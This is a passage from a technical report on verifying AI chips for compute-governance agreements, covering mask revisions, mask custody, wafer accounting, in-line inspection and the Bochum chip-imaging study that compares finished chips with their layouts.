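Nvidia's statements don't identify the layers it changed. *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* (Patel, Chu and Nishball, 2024) reported a rumour that the company was redesigning the die's top few wiring layers. The rumour also mentioned the bridge dies, small pieces of silicon that connect Blackwell's two large dies and have their own masks. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell Overcomes Delays, as GB200 Reportedly Sets for December Mass Production*, citing Taiwan's Commercial Times, reported changes to six mask layers, all in the wiring. The newspaper's sources said Nvidia had solved the problem by July and expected the updated chip to be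 ready in late October.

Nvidia's finance chief said in November that the new masks had improved yields, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia strong Q3, sees Hopper, Blackwell shipping in Q4*. CRN's *Jensen Huang* reported that Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025. Huang estimated that the trouble "probably cost us a couple of months", according to Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Admits First Nvidia Blackwell Chips Faced Hiccups*. Nvidia's gross margin also fell from 78.4 to 75.1 per cent in the quarter to July 2024, which the company attributed mainly to provisions for low-yielding Blackwell material and a higher share of new products.

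### Intel's correction of Cougar Point

More detail is public about an older case, Intel's Cougar Point chipset, a support chip that connects a PC's processor to its disks and other devices. On 31 January 2011, Intel announced that some of the chip's disk ports could degrade over time. It expected to spend $700 million on repairs and replacements and to lose $300 million in revenue that quarter. The Register's *Intel shakes off $1bn chipset flaw* (2011) reports that Intel had shipped nearly eight million of the chips and expected about 5 per cent to fail within three years of normal use.

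After speaking to an Intel vice-president, Shimpi (2011) reported in *The Source of Intel's Cougar Point SATA Bug* that the cause was a single transistor in the ports' clock circuit. It received too much voltage, so current leaked through it, and the leak could grow with age. The transistor was left over from an earlier design and served no purpose. Intel changed the wiring to cut off its voltage, and the chip otherwise worked as before.

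An earlier revision had introduced the fault. Shimpi found that the earliest versions of the chipset didn't have it, but every version that Intel sold did. Both Intel and the computer makers missed it in their tests. Channel Insider's *Intel Chip Flaw Disclosed* (2011) reports that an Intel spokesperson told Reuters the fault "didn’t show up under normal testing" and emerged only in stress tests.

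Intel's engineers confirmed the fault in the last week of January, and by the 31st the factory was making the corrected version. Intel planned to ship it from 14 February, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Shipping Revised Cougar Point Next Week* (2011). An approval procedure for revisions would have had to fit into those three weeks or delay the shipment.

### How engineers change a finished chip

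Intel could work so quickly because a factory builds a chip from the bottom up, starting with the transistors and then adding the wiring layer by layer. If a change affects only the wiring, the factory can reuse the masks for everything below it.

Designers prepare for late design changes by scattering spare cells across the die. These are unused logic gates and memory elements with their inputs tied to a fixed voltage. Suppose tests show that a circuit should wait for one more signal before it starts. Engineers correct the logic description, and software looks for a small change to the netlist with the same effect. The software then picks a spare gate near the circuit, disconnects its inputs from the fixed voltage and wires it into the circuit, leaving every transistor in place. If no suitable spare cell is nearby, the engineers may have to add transistors, which requires new masks for the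 lower layers and wafers started from scratch.

Other fixes don't need spare cells. Cougar Point needed one connection removed. Fixing a yield problem may require wider wires or a second vertical connection beside one that often fails. Even a small edit can require changing several masks, because moving a wire usually means moving the vertical connections above or below it, which have their own masks.

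Factories sometimes hold a few lots of wafers after building the transistors but before adding the wiring. If tests on the first chips reveal a fault, the factory can add corrected wiring to the held wafers, which saves weeks. The Register reported that Intel could apply its fix to many chips already in production.

The designer then gives the chip a new version label, called a stepping. By a common convention, a new letter means the transistor layers have changed, and a new digit means only the wiring has. Cougar Point went from B2 to B3, and an identification number that software can read from the chip went from 4 to 5. That number helps an inspector sort chips by version, but the designer sets it, so a chip with an undeclared change could keep the old one.

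### How often chips need new masks, and what they cost

Most new chips need at least one revision. A survey by Siemens and Wilson Research found in 2024 that only about 14 per cent of chip projects succeeded with their first silicon. The survey covers many kinds of chips, so the figure for AI processors may differ.

Revisions also continue after a chip goes on sale. Intel (2008) announced a new version of a laptop chipset, and Intel (2009) announced new versions of the X58 desktop chipset in February and the P55 in November. A later Intel notice describes a wiring change to the 8 Series chipsets to fix a fault in their USB ports. In its update for Cougar Point's family, Intel lists the known faults in each stepping and says it may fix some of them in a future one.

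Nvidia hasn't published the price of its replacement masks. If a full set for Blackwell has about 70 masks and costs between $10 million and $40 million, six masks at the average price would cost roughly $0.9 million to $3.4 million. The real figure was probably lower, because masks for the upper wiring layers are among the cheapest. That is a small sum compared with the $11 billion that Blackwell earned in one quarter. At 12 hours each, one machine could write all six masks in three days, a small part of the couple of months' delay. Most of the delay in such cases comes from finding the fault, designing the fix and processing wafers.

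### Why revisions are hard to approve

Intel's repair shows the difficulty. It permanently disabled a circuit by cutting the wiring that supplied it, and Intel could accurately describe it to customers as a "minor metal layer change" with no effect on the chip's functions. Someone who wanted to disable a licence check could make the same kind of edit and describe it in the same words.

The companies' own terms are therefore a poor basis for deciding which revisions need approval. TrendForce reported that the Blackwell fix didn't require a new tape-out, apparently meaning that Nvidia didn't have to replace the full mask set. An agreement that required inspection at every "tape-out" might have missed the fix. An exemption for changes that are not "functional" would have exempted both the Blackwell and Cougar Point revisions on the designer's word. It would be safer to require approval whenever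 a company orders a mask whose data differ from the approved version, for any die in the package, including the bridge dies.

Urgency makes this worse, because a company with a faulty product has good reasons to hurry, and an inspector who delays an honest repair does real damage. Researchers have also shown that someone can alter a finished layout quickly after sign-off, so a short interval between approval and mask making does not rule out tampering.

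Spare cells deserve attention at the first approval for the same reason. They are harmless while unconnected, but a later revision can connect them as working gates without changing the transistor masks. An inspector with a list of the spare cells can immediately see which ones a revision uses.

### Comparing the old and new layouts

The company would first declare the change it wants to make, giving the reason, the layers, the coordinates of the affected area, any change in the logic and the new version number.

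The inspector then compares the approved layout with the new one, layer by layer. Layout software can compute the XOR of the two versions of a layer, which is the area that shapes cover in exactly one of them. The result is empty where nothing has changed. The inspector then removes the declared area from the result. Anything left over is an undeclared change, and the company has to explain it. The calculation uses only the shapes, so renaming or reorganising parts of the file doesn't affect the result.

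If the designer's software regenerates all the filler metal, thousands of harmless differences may appear across the die and spoil this test. The simplest remedy is to require the company to keep the old filler everywhere outside the declared area. The inspector should also compare the layouts before the mask data, because a changed wire alters the optical corrections on its neighbours, which makes the changed area somewhat larger on the mask than in the layout.

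For Blackwell, an honest comparison would presumably have shown differences on about six layers and none on the other 64 or so. Inspectors would not need to recheck the masks for the unchanged layers, provided they had kept track of those masks since the first inspection.

Changing a small area can have a large effect, so the inspector extracts the netlist again and repeats the equivalence check. This works best when the company has declared no change in function, as Nvidia and Intel did. The old and new netlists should then compute the same thing, and a single mismatch disproves the declaration. If the revision is supposed to change the logic, somebody must first review the altered lines of the logic description, and the inspector then compares the new netlist with the revised description.

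Equivalence checking would probably have passed both the Cougar Point revision that introduced the fault and the one that removed it, because the problem was a voltage and the logic stayed the same. But the shape comparison would still list the altered wires. Inspectors should therefore ask for an explanation of any difference that reaches the mechanism's power supply, clock or sensors, even when the logic matches.

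The last technical step is to inspect the new masks against the new layout in the same way as the originals.

### A declared repair, honest and dishonest

In an invented example, a designer reports that some vertical connections often fail and asks to add a second connection beside each of 300 of them. The declared area is a rectangle of 400 by 100 micrometres. The licence circuit is 3 millimetres away, but a wire from it crosses the rectangle on its way to a group of arithmetic units. The wire carries a 1 when the licence is valid and a 0 when it isn't, and a gate passes data to the units only if the wire carries a 1.

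In the honest version, the comparison shows 300 added connections and slightly wider metal around them, all inside the rectangle. Each added connection links two wires that were already joined, so the circuit is unchanged and the old and new netlists match. The inspector can approve the layout and go on to the masks.

In the dishonest version, the new layout also cuts the licence wire inside the rectangle and joins the far end to the power supply, so the gate always receives a 1. The licence circuit and everything outside the declared area are unchanged, so the checks on both pass. The equivalence check fails because the gate now behaves differently in one of its four cases.

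| Licence signal | Data | Approved output | Revised output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two versions behave differently only when there is no valid licence, so a factory test that loaded a valid licence first would never reveal the change, however many patterns it ran.

Suppose instead that the failing connections were on the licence wire itself and the designer had to reroute it. The inspector should normally approve that repair, even though it touches the mechanism, if the wire still runs from the same output to the same gates. A ban on any change near the mechanism would block this repair and still allow the dishonest one.

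### What to do with the old masks

The old version of a chip can keep shipping after a new one is approved. A week after announcing the Cougar Point fault, Intel (2011) resumed shipping the faulty version to computer makers who promised to use it only in PCs that didn't depend on the affected ports. For the 8 Series, Intel told customers that they might keep receiving the old version until stocks ran out. Nvidia had shipped 13,000 Blackwell samples by November 2024, according to Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia feeds Wall Street's craving for Blackwell numbers*, but it hasn't said publicly which masks were used to make them.

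Chips made from an earlier version are no problem for an agreement if inspectors approved that version. But when a revision closes a loophole in the mechanism itself, the agreement needs a date after which the factory may no longer use the old masks.

The factory could also mix old and new masks. With six replaced, it briefly has both an old and a new mask for each of six layers, which makes 64 possible combinations. Inspectors have approved only two of them, all old and all new. Most of the other 62 would probably print chips that don't work, but one might leave the mechanism disconnected and the rest of the chip usable, even though every mask had passed inspection. Inspectors should therefore approve masks as a complete set. Once the factory has finished with the old six, inspectors should seal them or watch their destruction. They should also count the part-finished wafers, which could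 still be printed with either the old or the new masks.

### How much delay is worth accepting?

For a wiring change with no declared effect on function, a well-prepared inspector might need about a week, though this is a guess because nobody has run such a procedure on an AI chip. Comparing the shapes should take a computer hours, and the equivalence check perhaps a few days. Much of this could happen while the mask shop writes the new masks. Scanning six masks at five hours each would take around 30 hours. A revision that changes the logic near the mechanism could take far longer because people have to read and understand the new logic.

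At the sales rate of Blackwell's first big quarter, a week's delay would have held back about $850 million. Nvidia would probably have recovered most of that later, because demand exceeded supply, but it would have strongly resisted the delay. For Cougar Point, an extra week would have lengthened a three-week repair by a third while computer makers waited for parts.

Inspectors could avoid most of the delay by letting the factory start printing with the new masks and holding the finished chips until the review is complete. Wafers usually need weeks of further processing after a wiring change, which is long enough for the checks. The company might have to scrap the wafers if the inspectors rejected the revision, but that seems a reasonable risk for an honest company, which knows what it changed. The arrangement depends on inspectors controlling what leaves the factory, and they would be under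 heavy pressure to approve the revision once billions of dollars' worth of chips were waiting.

Putting the mechanism on a separate guarantee chip would reduce the number of revisions that matter. Nvidia could then have changed Blackwell's wiring to improve yield without reopening the approval of the guarantee chip's masks. The inspectors would only have had to confirm that the new wiring didn't give data another way in or out of the processor.

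## Custody of masks, second mask sets and printing without masks

Approving a complete set of masks, original or revised, is useful only if the factory then prints with those masks and no others. Chip factories already track their masks closely, because a dirty or misplaced one can spoil thousands of wafers before anyone notices. But a tracking system covers only the masks that someone has entered in it, so an inspector also has to find out whether there are others.

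### One mask from blank to destruction

An EUV mask for one wiring layer of an AI chip begins as a blank, a glass plate coated with thin films, which the mask shop buys from a specialist supplier. *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), a paper from the US defence-industry association NDIA, points out that someone can convert a mask shop's inspection images back into a layout file. Any images an inspector takes away would therefore need as much protection as the design.

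After the inspection, the inspector reads the identification code on the mask, watches the staff put the mask in its pod, and seals the pod. EUV masks travel in two nested pods that keep out particles. The outer pod usually has its own electronic tag, but a system that reads only this tag tracks the pod and not the mask inside, so somebody also has to read the mask's code whenever the pod is opened. An unbroken seal is better evidence than a matching code, because a code is easy to copy onto another mask.

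At the factory, staff check the mask's certificate, inspect the plate again and put it in an automated store. *Reticle management system* (Wiesler and Mariano, 2006), a patent for the equipment maker Brooks Automation, describes linking such stores to a central database. According to an advertisement for mask-tracking software (icada, 2008), the software also tracks movements, changes of status, repeat inspections, repairs and pellicle replacements. It can schedule an inspection after a set time or number of uses, and change the interval after a cleaning or repair.

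The mask moves between the store and the scanners for months. Between uses, the factory cleans it and checks that it still prints correctly, either by inspecting the mask itself or by looking for repeated faults on printed wafers. KLA sells equipment for both types of inspection.

Cleaning and repair are the weakest points in the chain of custody, because somebody has to take the mask out of its pod and sometimes send it to another site. Cleaning should leave the pattern unchanged, so an inspector could check the mask by comparing a few places with earlier images. A repair deliberately adds or removes material, so the inspector needs a new scan of at least the repaired area, and of the whole plate if nobody watched the repair.

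Masks also wear out. NDIA notes that factories periodically make new ones, especially for high-volume products. A replacement needs the same checks as the original, even if the order says it is identical. The inspector then reads the old plate's code, compares the plate with the images on file and watches someone destroy it. Otherwise the factory would have an extra working mask that the records list as scrap.

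### Who could falsify the records?

Factories record each mask's location, number of uses and cleaning schedule, according to *Reticle Management* (Adam, 2025), an article from the software company camLine. An inspector could compare these records with those that other departments and companies keep.

| Record | Who could falsify it | What an inspector could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Blanks bought, used and rejected | Mask shop | Suppliers' shipping records and the plates themselves |
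| Jobs run on the mask writer | Mask shop | Blanks used and finished masks |
| Mask movements, cleaning and repairs | Factory or repair shop | Seals and camera recordings |
| Exposures on each scanner | Factory | Wafer movements and a sealed counter in the scanner |
| Wafers started and scrapped | Factory | Wafer purchases and the scrap itself |
| Dies shipped | Foundry or packaging plant | The chip designer's receipts |

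These comparisons are much stronger when different companies keep the two records, but for AI chips one company often keeps both. Chan-UK Jeon, who used to run mask development at Samsung, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations As Key* (2025) that chipmakers' own mask shops make most EUV masks. The same management may therefore control the mask writer's job list, the inspection images and the scanner log.

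NDIA considers a direct attack on a physical mask less likely to succeed because several people would have to collude to get it past inspection. That is less reassuring if the company or its government is behind the attack, because either could tell the employees what to do.

An independent mask shop would help, and a National Academies workshop summary mentions that the US government has invested in trusted mask making. NDIA is sceptical of using a trusted mask shop with an untrusted foundry, which it says "closes the front and back doors but leaves the windows open". Part of its concern is that the foundry could still steal the design, which matters less for an agreement about mandated mechanisms. But the foundry could also get a mask from somewhere else, and the trusted shop's records would not show it.

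### Duplicates and alternate mask sets

An alternate mask set is an undeclared set that prints a different version of an approved chip. It does not have to be a full set, because if the two versions differ in only one wiring layer, the factory could use the approved masks for every other layer.

*Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Ashok, Turner and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem for bank cards. A foundry uses a separate mask to put a hidden circuit into a small share of the chips in a batch. The bank takes a few chips apart, finds nothing wrong and accepts the rest. The foundry would do this only if the gain exceeded the cost of the extra mask.

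That cost is not much of a deterrent for AI chips, because a few hundred working AI processors would sell for more than the cost of one EUV mask. Harry Levinson told Semiconductor Engineering that an EUV mask costs about six times as much as an ordinary one. Public estimates for Blackwell's mask set would then put the cost of one EUV mask at roughly $0.4 million to $1.7 million.

Ashok and colleagues propose measuring every chip's magnetic field, which doesn't damage the chip. In experiments on a reconfigurable chip, they could detect added circuits whose trigger took up as little as 0.5 per cent of the logic. Bypassing a licence check on an AI processor could take only a few gates, which would be a far smaller share of its logic.

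Inspectors cannot treat every second mask as suspicious. *Duplicate Reticles Management System* (Kyaw, Taylor and Fakhoury, 2023) describes how the chipmaker GlobalFoundries began using duplicates at one of its factories, partly so that production could continue if one mask was damaged or being cleaned. EUV increases the need for duplicates because, as Levinson notes, EUV masks have short lives and are out of use while the factory cleans and rechecks them.

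GlobalFoundries' method for managing duplicate masks assigns one mask to half of the scanners and the other to the rest, and the factory's software blocks every other pairing. An inspector with the list of permitted pairings could look for exposures that used other pairings and for changes to the list itself. However, the factory's staff control the software, so a log with no violations shows only that the recorded exposures followed the rules.

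### A balance for one layer

An inspector can test the logs by checking whether the totals add up. In an invented example, a factory starts 10,000 wafers of an approved AI chip and has two approved masks, A and B, for one wiring layer.

| Wafer exposures for the layer | Number |
|---|---|
| Wafers started | 10,000 |
| Scrapped before reaching the layer | −150 |
| Printed a second time because the first attempt was faulty | +200 |
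| Test wafers | +100 |
| Expected exposures | 10,150 |
| Logged for mask A | 5,230 |
| Logged for mask B | 4,920 |
| Total logged | 10,150 |

The faulty prints add to the total because a factory can strip off the light-sensitive coating and expose the same wafer again.

The inspector then follows the wafers to the end of the line. The factory scraps another 250, leaving 9,600. At 60 dies each, these carry 576,000 dies. If 70 per cent pass their tests, there are 403,200 good dies, of which the foundry has shipped 395,000 and holds 8,200 in stock. The inspector also needs to count the 172,800 rejects, since a die recorded as faulty may work.

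If the factory printed 100 of these wafers with an undeclared mask and left those exposures out of the log, the total for A and B would be 10,050, which is 100 too few. The inspector would probably notice if honest records are usually off by about 50 wafers. A shortfall of one lot, or 25 wafers, would look normal, but that lot would yield about 1,050 working dies. Counting dies is even less sensitive. If 71 per cent of dies were good and the factory reported 70 per cent, the difference would be 5,760 dies, the number on 96 wafers.

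A company that makes a secret mask would presumably falsify the log as well. If it recorded the secret mask's 100 exposures under mask A, the totals would balance. The inspector would then need evidence that the factory doesn't control, such as a sealed counter in each scanner and cameras at the mask store. Exposure times would be as useful as totals, because mask A can't print wafers while it is being cleaned, or in two scanners at once.

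The undeclared mask could also print wafers outside the declared 10,000, and the records for the approved chip would still balance. Detecting these extra wafers would require comparing totals for the whole factory: blank wafers bought with wafers started for all products, and exposures on each scanner with exposures for all products. These figures would reveal how much the factory makes for its other customers, so it might agree to show them only to a neutral auditor. In a factory that starts 100,000 wafers a month, 100 extra wafers are 0.1 per cent of the total, and ordinary errors could easily hide them.

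Machine hours are too coarse a measure to help much. At 150 wafers an hour, a scanner would need less than three days to print the layer on the whole order, and 40 minutes for 100 wafers. A mask writer that takes 12 hours per mask and runs 85 per cent of the time can write about 620 masks a year, so one extra mask would take up 0.16 per cent of its working time. The inspector instead needs a list of individual jobs, with the serial number of the blank used in each. For EUV, the list can be limited to multi-beam writers, because mask shops use these for EUV masks, according to Glen Scheid of Micron in Semiconductor Engineering's *Luminary Panel Sees Multi-Beam Mask Writers And Curvilinear Masks Key To 193i*.

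Blanks are probably the best thing to count. In the example, the mask shop might have used five blanks for this layer, with two in service as A and B, one spare and two rejected. An inspector can look at all five plates. A missing blank is also much more serious than a missing wafer, because one mask can print thousands of wafers.

Few companies supply EUV mask blanks. A market-research summary, *Global EUV Mask Blanks Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032*, puts the combined market share of the Japanese companies AGC and Hoya at more than 90 per cent. If both reported the serial number and buyer of every blank, an inspector could start from a nearly complete list. Their share may fall, because Samsung is bringing in Korean suppliers, according to the same summary, and Hoya acknowledges in its *Review of Operations* that customers may gradually spread their EUV blank orders among more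 companies. Blanks for non-EUV masks would need a separate count.

### IBM's in-line method

An inspector could examine the wafers during production instead of relying on logs. Effendi Leobandung of IBM presented a way to do this on 27 January 2026 at an event of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. The summary in *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026) describes it only briefly, as a non-destructive method that uses in-line data to detect malicious tampering during fabrication. In-line data are the images and measurements that a factory takes between production steps. Leobandung's patents and patent applications for IBM probably describe the same method or a similar one.

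*Inspection and Identification to Enable Secure Chip Processing* (Leobandung and Haensch, 2020) proposes putting an inspection machine controlled by a third party in the factory. After each patterning step, an electron microscope in the machine photographs every die on the wafer, and software compares the pictures with the original design. The machine would detect an unauthorised mask from the shapes that mask printed, even if the mask did not appear in any record.

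Photographing every die would take far too long in a factory that makes AI chips. With square pixels 10 nanometres across, one layer of one wafer would need about 700 trillion pixels, which would take eight days at a billion pixels a second. Photographing a single exposure of the largest size would take about 2.4 hours, which is feasible for an occasional wafer. One such picture could reveal a lot about the rest of the wafer, as long as the scanner didn't change masks partway through.

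*Secure Inspection And Marking Of Semiconductor Wafers For Trusted Manufacturing Thereof* (Leobandung, 2021) describes how a factory could hide an unauthorised layer by swapping wafers between inspections. The factory could show the inspector a good wafer, then use the approved mask to print the next layer on a different wafer that has the unauthorised layer. Because each new layer covers the previous one, the visible layer would be correct at the next inspection. The inspector therefore has to establish that this is the same wafer as before.

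In that application, Leobandung proposes marking the wafer. After a layer passes inspection, a machine implants atoms of an inert element at chosen places in the back of the wafer and records the position, depth and element. If the marks are missing later, somebody has swapped the wafer. Packaging plants usually thin a wafer by grinding its back, so the inspector would have to check the marks before that.

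Leobandung and Haensch suggest marking each die instead, by using an electron beam or a similar tool to damage between 10 and 1,000 randomly chosen bits in a small added memory. The damage doesn't show during production but appears in electrical tests at the end. The marks would survive when the packaging plant cuts up the wafer, so an inspector might be able to link a processor in a data centre to a wafer whose layers had passed inspection. The designer would have to add the memory to the chip, and the inspector would have to ensure that nobody could program another chip to give the same responses.

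Two other documents use natural variation instead of marks. *Secure semiconductor wafer inspection utilizing film thickness* (Leobandung, 2022) measures a film's thickness at several places, then measures the same places again after the factory has added more layers. *Wafer Inspection and Verification* (Leobandung, 2022) replaces the second measurement with an electrical test. A thinner insulating film gives a higher capacitance and a wider wire has a lower resistance, so the inspector can calculate the buried dimensions from outside and compare them with the measurements taken while the layer was still visible.

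The electrical version looks the most practical, because factories already put small test structures between the dies for similar measurements. Whether it can tell wafers apart depends on how much they differ. If thickness varies over a range ten times as large as the measurement error, one reading sorts wafers into about ten groups. Six independent readings would give a million combinations, but readings on the same wafer tend to rise and fall together, so the real number would be much smaller. Good factories also work hard to keep their wafers alike, which makes them harder to tell apart. A patent doesn't have to show that a method works at production scale, so these methods would still need a trial in which someone secretly swaps wafers and inspectors try to detect the swap.

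IBM's approach fits US defence policy. The U.S. Air Force's *MQA Report* quotes a 2022 congressional report that describes a strategy called quantifiable assurance, which relies on data that commercial chip factories already produce. The factory also controls those data, which is a weakness for an international agreement. A sealed inspection machine would solve part of the problem, as would a scanner that signed a record of each exposure, with the codes of the mask and the wafer. SEMI (2026) reports a similar recommendation from Daniel O'Loughlin of Qualcomm, who wants cryptographic links between production steps because no single company can see every step.

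### Can small defects identify a mask?

A speck on a mask may leave a small fault, called a repeater, at the same place in every exposure. If each mask has its own pattern of repeaters, an inspector could examine a wafer and tell which of two duplicate masks printed it, or whether an unknown mask did.

Sanapala, Cross and colleagues (2017), in *EUV reticle print verification with advanced broadband optical wafer inspection*, studied repeaters to find out when a mask needs cleaning. The researchers, from KLA and the Belgian research centre imec, printed wafers with an EUV mask that had deliberate defects of many sizes. They scanned the wafers and used software to pick out faults that recurred at the same position. Apart from the deliberate defects, the software flagged 29 natural repeaters, and 50 when the researchers put a different film under the light-sensitive coating to make faults easier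 to see.

That would be more than enough to identify a mask if its defects stayed in the same places. Suppose two unrelated masks each have 50 repeaters scattered at random over the full exposure area of 26 by 33 millimetres. The chance that any repeater on one mask lies within a thousandth of a millimetre of a repeater on the other is about 1 in 100,000. A wafer that shared ten repeaters with an approved mask would almost certainly have come from it.

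A failure to match would be much harder to interpret. Changing one film raised the count from 29 to 50, even though the mask was the same. Small defects also don't print every time, and some of the deliberate ones appeared at as few as 11 per cent of the places the researchers examined. Particles collect on a mask during use, and cleaning removes some of them. The experiment didn't follow the natural repeaters over months of production. It also used a test mask. A mask shop tries to repair every printable defect on a mask for a commercial chip, so a good production mask may have too few repeaters to identify it.

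The inspector could ask the mask shop to add a different small code to each duplicate mask instead. The code would print on every wafer and be easy to read, but anyone making an undeclared mask could copy it. Accidental defects are harder to copy, so codes and defects would work well together. KLA sells a system for monitoring repeating defects from EUV masks, so some factories may already have the necessary scans. The inspector would need a reference wafer from an exposure that someone had watched, and a new one each time the mask was cleaned.

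### Electron beams that print without a mask

Some machines draw a chip's pattern directly on the wafer with electron beams. They need no mask, so an inspector who checked only masks would miss chips made this way.

The French research institute Leti and the Dutch company Mapper demonstrated printing without masks in 2018, according to EEJournal's *Leti and Mapper Develop Individualized Chips with Maskless Lithography in CMOS Process* (2018). They used a machine with 65,000 beams to print one layer of vertical connections in a 40-nanometre process. They wanted to give every chip its own code, which a mask can't do. In their announcement, they described the machine's speed as "compatible with optical systems" but didn't say how many wafers it could print per hour.

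A newer machine from the US company SecureFoundry also has 65,000 beams and, according to the company, is based on a design pioneered in Europe. Silicon Semiconductor's *SecureFoundry aims to redefine chipmaking with Hyper-Beam Array (HBA) Lithography System* reports that the machine patterned a 100-millimetre wafer in 15 minutes. A 300-millimetre wafer has nine times the area, so one layer would take 2 hours and 15 minutes at the same rate. The best optical scanners handle more than 200 such wafers an hour. One electron-beam machine would need more than two and a half years to print a single layer on the 10,000 wafers in the earlier example.

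The machine is also too coarse for the finest parts of an AI chip. SecureFoundry offers it for processes between 22 and 65 nanometres. Process names aren't literal sizes, so the narrowest wires in a 22-nanometre process are actually about 40 nanometres wide, while those on the finest layers of a chip like Blackwell are roughly 14. Electron-beam printing therefore can't replace an AI processor's masks in either detail or volume.

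Electron-beam writing could still matter for some layers. The upper wiring layers of an advanced chip are much coarser, and SecureFoundry promotes its machine for mixed production, in which masks print some layers and electron beams print others. One lot of 25 wafers would take a little over two days per layer. An inspector could notice this because the wafers would lack a scanner exposure for that layer, leaving a gap in the balance, and would make an unusual trip to another machine. An in-line picture would also show the wrong pattern, however the factory had printed it. It would be sensible to require factories to declare any direct-writing machine and include it in the exposure log.

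Electron-beam printing is a greater concern for flexHEG's separate guarantee processor. Using an older process would make the processor easier to inspect, but would also make its features large enough for an electron-beam machine to print. If each processor die measured 10 square millimetres, a wafer would hold about 6,500. The 403,200 good AI dies in the example would then need only 62 wafers of guarantee processors, assuming every processor worked, and one machine could print a layer on all 62 in six days.

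The same machine could have a legitimate use there, because writing an individual code into each guarantee processor would make the chips easier to trace. SecureFoundry's founder, Lex Keen, says its system provides an auditable record for every die. But if every die is different, approving one pattern no longer covers them all. Inspectors would have to check the data sent to the machine and confirm that the dies differ only in the area reserved for the code.

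## Comparing finished chips with their layouts in the Bochum study

Mask checks and factory records can't confirm what the factory built. To find out, an inspector can open a finished chip, photograph its circuits and compare them with the approved layout. Few researchers have published a complete trial of this method. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023) tried it on four chips and found 37 of 40 deliberate changes. However, even the most advanced of these chips was far simpler than an AI processor.

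### Forty changes to find

The research group had both the finished chips and their layout files because one member, Thorben Moos, had designed the chips during his doctorate at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany. Foundries had made them on 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office also took part in the study.

*Detecting manipulations in microchips* (Ruhr University Bochum, 2023) explains that the "red team" altered the layout files rather than the chips because nobody can add a circuit to a finished chip. The "blue team" had to find every place where a chip differed from its file, without knowing what to look for or where. Its task was the same as if a factory had altered the chips.

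Each layout file contained ten changes. Four replaced a working logic cell with a filler cell, which only occupies unused space, so the chip appeared to contain logic that a factory had added in a gap. The other six replaced a logic cell with a different one of the same size, to imitate a factory swapping cells. Altogether, the changes affected about one cell in 85,000.

### From packaged chip to cell-by-cell comparison

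The wiring on the front of a chip hides the cells, so the blue team worked from the back. It removed silicon with a computer-controlled milling machine, then etched away more with choline hydroxide, an alkaline solution. A scanning electron microscope took several thousand overlapping pictures of the lowest layer, which contains the cells.

Software joined the pictures into one large image. Because the image showed the back of the chip, it was a mirror image of the layout. Small errors in joining the pictures also made it slightly trapezoidal, so the team stretched the layout's coordinates to fit. The software could then cut out the picture of each cell and check it.

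To find added logic, the software looked for bright dots where the layout file showed filler cells. These dots are vias, the vertical connections between a cell and the wiring, and filler cells have practically none. To find swaps, the software compared each cell with a cell of the same name elsewhere on the chip and flagged any that looked different.

This comparison requires only the outline and name of each cell. The public dataset, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, contains no other design data and replaces the names with anonymous labels. A chip designer could give inspectors a similar file without revealing the rest of the layout, although inspectors would still learn a lot from the photographs.

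Puschner and colleagues reported these results:

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Swapped cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
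| Software time (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The times don't include preparing the chips. *Unlocking Hardware Security*, by Walendy, e7p and Becker, says that taking the pictures requires advanced laboratory equipment but that ordinary computers can analyse them. Somebody also has to adjust the software to each set of pictures, and the instructions for emsec's *ChipSuite*, the program that the Bochum group published, advise spending no more than a day on this.

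All three misses were swaps on the 28-nanometre chip. With only six swaps per chip, the study can't give a reliable detection rate, but it suggests that smaller features make swaps harder to see. Dust and debris also caused problems. On the smallest chip, one speck or hair could hide a whole row of cells. The researchers thought a clean room and a microscope built for photographing chips would help.

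In 2026, *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* re-analysed the pictures with better software and found all the swaps. Some cells with different functions still look alike in such pictures, but designers can avoid using them. Leaving them out made a 28-nanometre test design only 0.013 per cent larger, so an agreement could reasonably require it.

### Why the inspector still needs an approved layout

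Puschner and colleagues assumed that the original layout was free of hidden changes and looked only for differences between it and the chip. If a designer submitted a layout with an unconnected licence circuit and the factory built it faithfully, the comparison would show no differences. An inspector who examines only finished chips and not masks therefore still needs the design file checked and approved first.

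The inspector also has to keep a copy of that file, or at least its hash. The study's red team created every discrepancy by editing files, and a company that supplied the file only when the inspector opened the chip could likewise edit it to match whatever the factory had built.

Revisions also complicate the comparison. If Nvidia's mask change altered six layers of Blackwell, an early sample would differ from the revised layout in many places, even though nobody had tampered with either version. The inspector therefore needs to know which approved version a chip should match.

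Comparing finished chips with each other requires no layout and can reveal a chip that differs from the rest, but it would not detect that every chip in a batch lacked the mechanism. An inspector could instead photograph every layer, trace the shapes, extract the netlist from them and compare it with a public logic description of the mechanism. This method also needs no layout file, but it takes much more laboratory work and still requires an agreed logic description.

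### Could this work on a whole AI chip?

The blue team's microscope took 36 hours to image a little under 1 square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip. At that rate, imaging the 814 square millimetres of Nvidia's H100 would take about three and a half years. The H100 also has smaller features, which require higher-resolution images.

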